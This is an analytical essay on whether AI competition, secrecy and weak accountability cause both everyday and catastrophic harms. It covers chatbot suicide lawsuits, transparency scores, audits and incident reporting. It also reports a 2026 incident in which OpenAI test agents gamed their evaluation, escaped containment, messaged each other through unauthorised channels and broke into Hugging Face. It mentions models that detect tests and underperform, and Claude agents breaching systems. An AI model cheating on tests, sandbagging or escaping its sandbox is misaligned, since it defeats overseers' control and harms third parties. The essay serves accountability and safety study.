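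The OpenAI case is better evidence for a different complaint, that companies take catastrophic risk more seriously than everyday harm. OpenAI already checked its most advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it tested their answers about suicide. By its own account, though, its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its work on the safety risks it tracked. Critics could reasonably cite that admission. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

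### The chatbot suicide lawsuits

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A judge had already allowed most of a similar case against another chatbot maker, Character.AI, to proceed.

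In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines blame competition directly. They allege that in spring 2024 Sam Altman learned that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. They quote an unnamed employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

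The complaint attributes the word "squeezed" to OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks before each release. If the allegation is true, a single deadline weakened precautions against both kinds of harm, and it would be a very direct example of a shared cause.

Even so, it wouldn't prove that the rush caused Raine's death. He died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI released several major updates in that time. A rushed launch better explains a fault in the first version than one that lasted nearly a year.

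The Raines also blame choices that had little to do with the launch schedule. Five days before the launch, they say, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation". They also argue that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on those tests for safely handling requests for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it with multi-turn conversations. Another month of single-question tests would also have missed the problem, though testers with more time might have thought of a better test.

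OpenAI has conceded part of this. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". That admission does not establish whether the company shortened its tests because of Google.

More cases followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a court motion covering eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The cases are now being heard together in San Francisco, where a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 11 June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), dated the same day, repeats the claim that Altman cut months of testing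 to one week.

Eight state attorneys general joined in suing OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of rushing out releases with too little safety testing. Their complaints cover suicide, dangerous medical advice and "rogue" AI agents, for which they cite the Hugging Face hack. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. These state lawyers think harm to teenagers and loss of control over agents belong in the same lawsuit.

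The claim that OpenAI shortened its testing to beat Google is still an allegation. Several complaints repeat it, but they rely partly on the same press reports and former employees. In late 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Shorter tests and looser promises

The lawsuits concern a 2024 launch, but signs of the same pressure appeared later. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4 got six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester from that report as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the same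 report as saying that insiders attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

Both accounts rely on one newspaper's sources, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Fewer days of testing also don't necessarily make the tests worse. OpenAI said that month that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, and it has also described giving outside testers early versions of its models. But people involved told the *Financial Times* that testing had become less thorough, which automation was supposed to prevent.

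Companies' written promises are stronger evidence because the companies themselves cite their rivals in them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company manages severe risks. It states that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). It allows OpenAI to loosen its rules but is not evidence that the company has done so.

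Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training any model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The chief executives' calls for a joint slowdown that September rested on much the same reasoning.

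Anthropic's commitments under the policy now depend partly on its position in the race. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match them and delay if necessary. In a close race against careless rivals, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors predicted, since the leading developer in their model can also take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

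Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited three other reasons for weakening its promise. Its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and some of the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. By its own account, the dangerous situation, in which it pauses and less careful developers overtake it, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore acted partly because of a race it expected to get worse.

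Competition can also raise standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Competition could now lower standards instead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's honesty about what it can do alone, but expresses concern that others will use the revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

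Nearly all of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk, because that is what the policies cover. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI gives priority to dangers that are, among other things, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable", which rules out most harms that build up slowly. In the same update, it moved the risk of AI persuasion from the framework to its other rules. The case that competition led companies to cut precautions against present harms still depends mainly on the lawsuits.

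### Harms that need no frontier race

Many of the harms that most concern the AI ethics community don't come from frontier models. A welfare office that buys software to flag likely fraudsters has no competitors. Its claimants can't go to another office, and they are the ones who go without money when the software is wrong. Much the same is true of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. An employer who tracks warehouse workers all day has competitors, but they compete on delivery prices, and none of them needs the world's most capable AI.

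Complaints about such systems also predate the current race. Baum wrote about racial bias in criminal sentencing in 2018, the year of Gebru's study of facial recognition and four years before ChatGPT. These cases resemble the company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage, and so skips the tests whether or not it has a rival.

Critics therefore look for causes elsewhere. Some blame business models that reward companies for holding people's attention, and the state attorneys general argue something similar when they treat ChatGPT's flattery as a way to make users dependent. Others blame the concentration of power in a few firms, or public agencies that buy software to save money without asking how often it makes mistakes. Companies that sell scoring software also compete for contracts, and a vendor might win one by promising more and testing less, but this competition is separate from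 the race to build frontier models, and slowing that race would do nothing to stop it.

A useful test is whether a harm would have been smaller if frontier developers had taken more time. More time would probably have reduced the harm from unsafe chatbots, at least in part. It would also reduce the risks from AI agents that escape their test environments and from models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The same few companies build all of these systems, and a single launch date can cut short the tests for each. More time would not have reduced the harm from biased welfare scoring, predictive policing or most workplace surveillance, although cheaper and more capable models may help those practices spread.

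Competition between developers is only a partial cause of harm from deepfakes. Companies that compete to sell image and video tools have a reason to relax their restrictions, but people can also make deepfakes with free software that no company supervises. Competition may also contribute to labour abuses by pushing developers to hire cheap contractors on tight deadlines, but low pay and bad conditions in outsourced work are much older than AI.

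People who agree that the race is dangerous may still want opposite remedies. Armstrong and his co-authors thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors was to encourage teams to merge. In their model, a merger of two leading laboratories would usually make everyone safer. Someone who thinks present harms come from too much power in too few companies would expect the same merger to make those harms worse.

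## Secrecy and weak accountability as shared causes

A company in a hurry is more likely to skip a test if nobody outside will find out and nobody can punish it when something goes wrong. Secrecy and weak accountability could therefore make the effects of competition worse. They also occur outside the race between frontier developers. For example, a welfare office with no competitors can still refuse to explain how its software works.

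An AI system is opaque when outsiders can't see how it works or how a company built, tested and deployed it. Some of this opacity comes from the models themselves. Engineers train a large model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, which nobody can yet read as a programmer reads code. Connor Leahy, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 in his college dormitory in 2019. He told Democracy Now! that he had built the system but "was not able to understand it". The rest of the opacity comes from companies that withhold what they know.

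Suppose a bank's lending model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than applicants from another with similar finances. The model may rely on a stand-in for ethnicity, such as postcode, without even the vendor knowing. Or the vendor may have measured the gap and kept the result to itself. Either way, a rejected applicant can't show what went wrong.

A dangerous capability can go unnoticed for the same two reasons. If testers ask a model to plan a cyberattack and it fails, they learn only that it failed with those instructions and tools. Another tester might get a better result with different ones. The company may also have a stronger model that it uses only internally, which outsiders can't test because they don't know it exists.

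Disclosure may do more to reduce present harms than catastrophic risk, though, because reducing catastrophic risk also requires research into how models work. Some software that scores people is a simple formula, and anyone could check it for bias if the agency published it. A frontier model would remain hard to understand even if its maker published everything, because the maker doesn't fully understand it either.

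### How much the companies disclose

The best measure of company secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models used as the basis for other products. The researchers ask 100 questions about each company and its main model, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. In the latest edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens when something goes wrong. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

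| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 36.

The changes from year to year result partly from the method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which prompted many to publish new information. In 2025 they rewrote the questions and made several harder. But secrecy also seems to have increased. AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed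 to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and with what effects. Training data strongly affects discrimination. Gebru told Democracy Now! that the internet, from which these models learn, "represents hegemonic views", and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. Outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on will find it harder to predict which groups it will treat badly. Computing power matters to both communities because it affects the environment and roughly indicates how capable a model may be.

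Companies say more about their tests for risks, but outsiders often can't repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. In Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru complained of the same failing and of poor documentation, and called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". People worried about catastrophe need reliable tests just as much.

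IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, though IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a company racing to build the most capable model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses generally scored higher.

The two communities can still disagree about how open companies should be. The index awards a point to companies that release their model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it. Open weights let independent researchers look for bias. But Perrigo (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that they also let other people remove the safeguards. A company can hardly recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone worried about catastrophe could want companies to publish every answer on the list but keep the weights secret.

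### The break-in at Hugging Face

Disclosure does little good if nobody can act on it. Accountability means knowing who must answer for a harm, to whom, and with what consequence. If a bank blames its vendor for a biased loan decision and the vendor blames the bank's data, the applicant doesn't know whom to complain to. An incident in July 2026 raised the same questions about a much more capable system.

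OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have and cut them off from the internet, but they got out. They communicated through unauthorised channels and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test. They also broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model did most of it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

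When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI didn't learn until 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

The fullest account of the causes is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some of the same kinds of behaviour in training. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they misjudged how OpenAI would mark it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp the significance. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's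 current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Both kinds of opacity contributed. Nobody had predicted what the models would do, and information that might have helped stayed within one part of the company. Outsiders knew even less. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI didn't reply when the newsletter asked whether the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of danger in the company's own rules.

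Accountability was weaker than OpenAI's long public report might suggest. OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred", so there was little doubt that it had to answer for what happened, but it was much less clear to whom. Platformer notes that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail, although some governments now impose disclosure duties on developers. OpenAI also invited the outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who had six days. OpenAI itself decided to pause some training and put its largest planned training run on hold, at considerable cost.

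Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. It then praised OpenAI's cooperation and seemed unlikely to sue. No outside authority demanded an answer in court until October, when eight state attorneys general cited the hack in their lawsuit.

### Rogue agents or a careless company

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Many safety researchers agreed, since they had long feared that a system would escape its test environment and do real damage. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Democracy Now! that people should expect such events given "how little we understand it and how primitive our techniques are". Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception by AI models, said similar behaviour had appeared at several companies. He told Scientific American that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still can't.

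In *The Other AIs* (2026), Meghan Houser argues that OpenAI hid "suspiciously lax" security behind talk of autonomy. She calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to, as when a clerk says the computer refused a benefit claim. In Houser's view, OpenAI presented a weapon it had built as a mysterious creature it had discovered, then asked for more resources to control it. She thinks this distracted people from asking why OpenAI had switched off the safeguards.

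Heidy Khlaaf makes the engineering version of this argument. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She says that talk of intent lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising its models' power.

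OpenAI's findings support much of this. When it later tested the model with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, precautions it already had, attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The failures at other companies are also weaker evidence than Hobbhahn suggests, because several companies can be careless in the same way. Anthropic's agents hacked real systems during tests too, but Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments in both cases.

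Still, Khlaaf probably goes too far. OpenAI says it had tested the barrier around the agents, and that they got through it by combining flaws nobody had known about. Better monitoring would have limited the damage but not removed the agents' tendency to cheat. However, OpenAI has a stake in this account, and outsiders depend on it for most of the evidence.

Whether the agents "went rogue" also matters less than it seems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He meant this to reassure people, but a standard fear in AI safety is that an AI will cause harm by doing what it was asked. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, for example, follows its makers' instructions without any malice.

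Houser's suspicion is more persuasive as a criticism of OpenAI's public relations than as a claim that it hid its mistakes, because the company published most of the failures that she and Khlaaf complain about. But the phrase "a warning shot for the world" does make one company's negligence sound like everyone's problem. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar point more generally, arguing that people now treat superintelligence as more urgent than corporate accountability.

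Houser also distrusts the investigators because one of METR's leaders expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. An investigator who believes in a danger can still describe an incident accurately, but OpenAI could have pre-empted the objection by also inviting a sceptic such as Khlaaf.

### Existing law and the fear of capture

Gebru charged on Democracy Now! that technology leaders want to police themselves and escape existing law. This is also a legal argument, since laws against discrimination, unsafe products and computer intrusion already exist and don't exempt companies for using new technology. Special rules for AI have to start by defining what is special about it. The companies know most about that, so they are well placed to write rules that suit them, which is the regulatory capture Gebru fears.

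Sarah Myers West of AI Now says in the institute's *What Normal Americans Not AI Companies Want for AI* that OpenAI's earlier calls for regulation always contained a qualifier, such as asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above a certain threshold. That left out everything the company was already selling. A safety researcher might reply that a threshold spares small firms and hobbyists from rules meant for dangerous models. A threshold can do both, so it matters whether existing laws still apply below it.

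Current law supports Gebru on at least one point. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, says that "AI did it" is not currently a legal excuse and that whoever operates the system would probably be liable. But courts have not yet tested this in a case involving an escaped agent, and a victim on good terms with the company may never sue.

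There is also evidence that large AI companies capture regulation, though mainly by means other than talk of extinction. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of capture. Most often, they found companies trying to shape how people talk about AI, and evading existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law or interpreting it in their own favour. The second finding fits Gebru's complaint well. But the arguments most often used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Those are mostly arguments for less regulation, and people who warn of catastrophe usually want more. Because the study relied on news articles, it could find only lobbying that journalists had noticed.

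In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the capture story. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

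This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that companies didn't invent it. It is weaker evidence against capture, which doesn't require insincerity. An executive who believes AI is dangerous may also believe his own company is the safest to build it, and may ask for rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Houser herself accepts that there are many true believers.

### When a lawsuit comes too late

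The safety side's main objection to relying on existing liability law is that a court can't repair a catastrophe. It can order a company to compensate someone for a lost job or a stolen password, but it can't bring back a million people, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue.

Liability is also supposed to prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid paying damages. This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The damage multiplied by its probability is $50 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $5 billion. Because it bears no more than a tenth of the risk it creates, it may decide that the release is worth it.

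Critics who focus on present harms have reached a similar conclusion. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and other US jurisdictions that it had designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now, welcomed the settlement but said the harms had already caused suicides. Money can't make up for those deaths. In Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It's Too Late* (2026), Kak argues that society can't rely on fines or litigation "after harms have already transpired" and needs rules that deal with the business model.

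Gebru's position is compatible with this as long as new rules add to existing law. The two conflict when a special regime replaces existing law, for example by protecting companies that follow a voluntary standard from lawsuits. Someone who wants to address both concerns could therefore support licences for the most dangerous models but oppose any immunity that came with them.

### Who has to answer

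Both sides can hold a company responsible without settling whether AI agents have intentions. Under an old common-law rule, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and injures someone, however careful the keeper was. The duty is so strict because the tiger acts independently. A company can use its agents' autonomy as an excuse only if people let it treat that autonomy as an act of nature. A safety researcher who thinks that AI agents can act in ways nobody directed therefore has a reason to want OpenAI held to a higher standard.

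Both sides of the dispute also agree that secrecy is a problem. Khlaaf would want to know who decided to run the tests without the usual monitoring, and METR wanted to know why the models behaved as they did. Answering either question requires access to OpenAI's records. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the attack that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company makes its money from openly shared AI, but people on both sides would agree with him.

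They agree much less about what a responsible company should do next. If Khlaaf is right, OpenAI could prevent another such incident with competent engineering, and a court could punish it for failing to. If Krueger is right that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, even a careful company may lose control of a sufficiently capable model, and holding it liable won't supply the missing knowledge. Leahy wants governments to treat building superintelligence as a crime, like building a nuclear bomb. To critics who don't believe AI systems act independently, such a law would ban something imaginary while the company kept selling the products that already do harm.

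## Whether the same audits, disclosure rules and liability serve both

Khlaaf and Krueger disagree about why OpenAI's agents escaped, but both have a reason to want outsiders to inspect the company. The "address both" reply relies heavily on remedies of this kind, which people can support whether they worry more about present harms or catastrophic risks. Audits, in which someone other than the maker checks a system or company against a stated standard, look especially promising. But the word covers very different kinds of work, so the overlap between what the two concerns require may be smaller than the shared term suggests.

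### A hiring-bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate bias.

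The auditor normally starts with records of how the tool treated real applicants. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moved forward. The auditor then compares each group with the one the tool selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the customary four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

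A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination. With so few applicants, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated men and women alike. The problem is worse for small groups. In one of DCWP's worked examples, every sex and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom only 17 applied, is 0.789. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The auditor could also have left them out, because the rule allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

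According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad audit result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The city doesn't approve auditors either.

### A capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can break into a well-defended server. They build a replica of such a server, give the model hacking tools and run 100 independent trials, and the model fails every time.

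Its chance of success could still be above zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it fails all 100 times is (1 − *p*)^100. The testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

They can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials with no break-ins. A 3 percent success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because it gives about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

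The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attacks. A criminal might have better tools than the testers, or the model might detect the test and perform below its ability. Repeating the same trial thousands of times wouldn't reveal either problem.

Real evaluations are often less orderly than this. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary of the assessment before METR approved the final text.

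### What the two audits share

| | Hiring-bias audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ratio of selection rates | Success rate on dangerous or difficult tasks |
| Evidence | Mostly records of past decisions | Trials that testers design |
| Expertise | Statistics and employment law | Cybersecurity, biology or AI research |
| Timing | Before first use, then every year | Usually before release |
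| Who is covered | Employers in one city that use such tools | A few frontier developers |

Because the harms differ, a hiring audit checks for patterns in a tool's ordinary behaviour, while a capability evaluation tests for the worst a model can do. An employer might tolerate a tool that misjudges one applicant in a thousand, but nobody should accept that failure rate from a model when each failure gives a user a working recipe for a pathogen.

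The two kinds of audit have more in common in what makes them trustworthy. Both require auditors who are independent of the company but have access that it controls. New York bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a study in which accountants subject to that board's inspections did better work than those it could not inspect. A similar body could help in New York, where anyone who meets the independence rules can audit a hiring tool.

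Testers also need legal protection. A researcher who sends fake CVs to a hiring tool and one who tries to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent may both break a company's terms of use. *Outsider Oversight* warned that outside auditors often faced great legal risks and retaliation. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect people who test systems in good faith and follow good practice. A safe harbour would cover both researchers without anyone having to decide whose work matters more.

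Both kinds of audit also need to be published. New York requires employers to post their impact ratios, while frontier developers have much more say over what outsiders publish about their models.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a single audit that would cover much of both agendas. It would examine a whole company for misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as self-harm and emotional dependence on chatbots. One such audit of OpenAI could have examined both the flattering chatbot and the barrier around the hacking agents. But their examples don't include discrimination, and the proposal leaves out companies that only use other firms' models, so it would not cover a welfare office with biased scoring software.

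Brundage and colleagues' proposal could still help with hiring. They argue that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Developers change their models constantly, so a hiring tool may behave differently a few months after its bias audit.

### How much auditors need to see

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than type in questions and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for also giving auditors white-box access, which lets them study a model's internal workings and train it further, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's own test results.

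Casper and colleagues drew on both present harms and catastrophic risks to make their case. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the system's answers without fixing the bias. Extra training can also bring out dangerous abilities that a model doesn't normally show. The researchers suggested secure research rooms and legal agreements to stop auditors from leaking a company's secrets.

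Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each network could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. They tried this on three tasks:

- **Estimating bias.** The networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More questions and more computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model.
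- **Catching a dishonest company.** The networks had to spot when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The networks judged whether language models were lying. Some view of the internals was crucial, but seeing more didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

This suggests that the two communities should bargain for different things. A group that investigates biased hiring might gain more from additional records than from access to the model's internals, and companies may share records more readily. But the second task gives that group a reason to want internal access too, since a company could pass an audit of a biased tool by giving the auditor false answers. The bias experiment used 1,650 small artificial models with five input features each, so the relative value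 of records and internal access could differ for commercial hiring software.

In practice, companies still set the terms of outside investigations. Goyal and colleagues report that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the investigators' report.

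### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent work for Anthropic is an example of an audit of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the argument, because such claims can't be checked with a single ratio.

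Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version, which included examples missing from the public one, and those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

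The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues used only the written report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made some minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

METR had much deeper access than before for two documents it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, on the grounds that it could help competing developers move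 faster.

Reviews like these could also cover present harms. A company could set out its case that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers, and child psychologists could check the evidence claim by claim. METR's existing reviews wouldn't show whether a product causes such harms, because an unbiased hiring tool and a heavily biased one could both run on a model that METR had correctly judged unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

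### Reporting flaws and incidents

Users and researchers keep finding flaws in AI systems between audits. Shayne Longpre and others argued in 2025 that the channels for reporting these flaws were hard to use and didn't work together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these channels and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Some channels accepted only security weaknesses. A researcher who found a trick that defeated several companies' safeguards had to report it to each company separately.

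To connect these channels, they built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send the same report to several developers, security bodies and public databases. It accepts reports of any flaw, which they define to include safety problems, security weaknesses and other undesirable effects. Someone could use it to report that a chatbot gives worse career advice to women or that it explains how to culture anthrax. Few other remedies serve both kinds of harm so fully. The two reports would need different treatment, though, because publishing the first would help people protect themselves, while publishing details of the second could help someone commit murder. The form also doesn't oblige companies to fix the flaws reported to them.

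Rules that require companies to report incidents overlap less, because lawmakers have to decide what counts as an incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of critical incidents. A biased hiring tool is even harder to fit into such a rule, because there may be no single event to report. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

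Companies can also overlook their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which that search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for outside review would be just as useful if the missed transcripts contained conversations with suicidal teenagers.

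### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees often learn long before any auditor that their company skipped a test. Protecting employees from dismissal could help an engineer who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm as much as one who finds that a model can escape its test environment. Both communities can cite cases. Google fired Gebru after a dispute over a paper largely about present harms, and the lawsuits against OpenAI rely partly on what former employees say about rushed safety tests.

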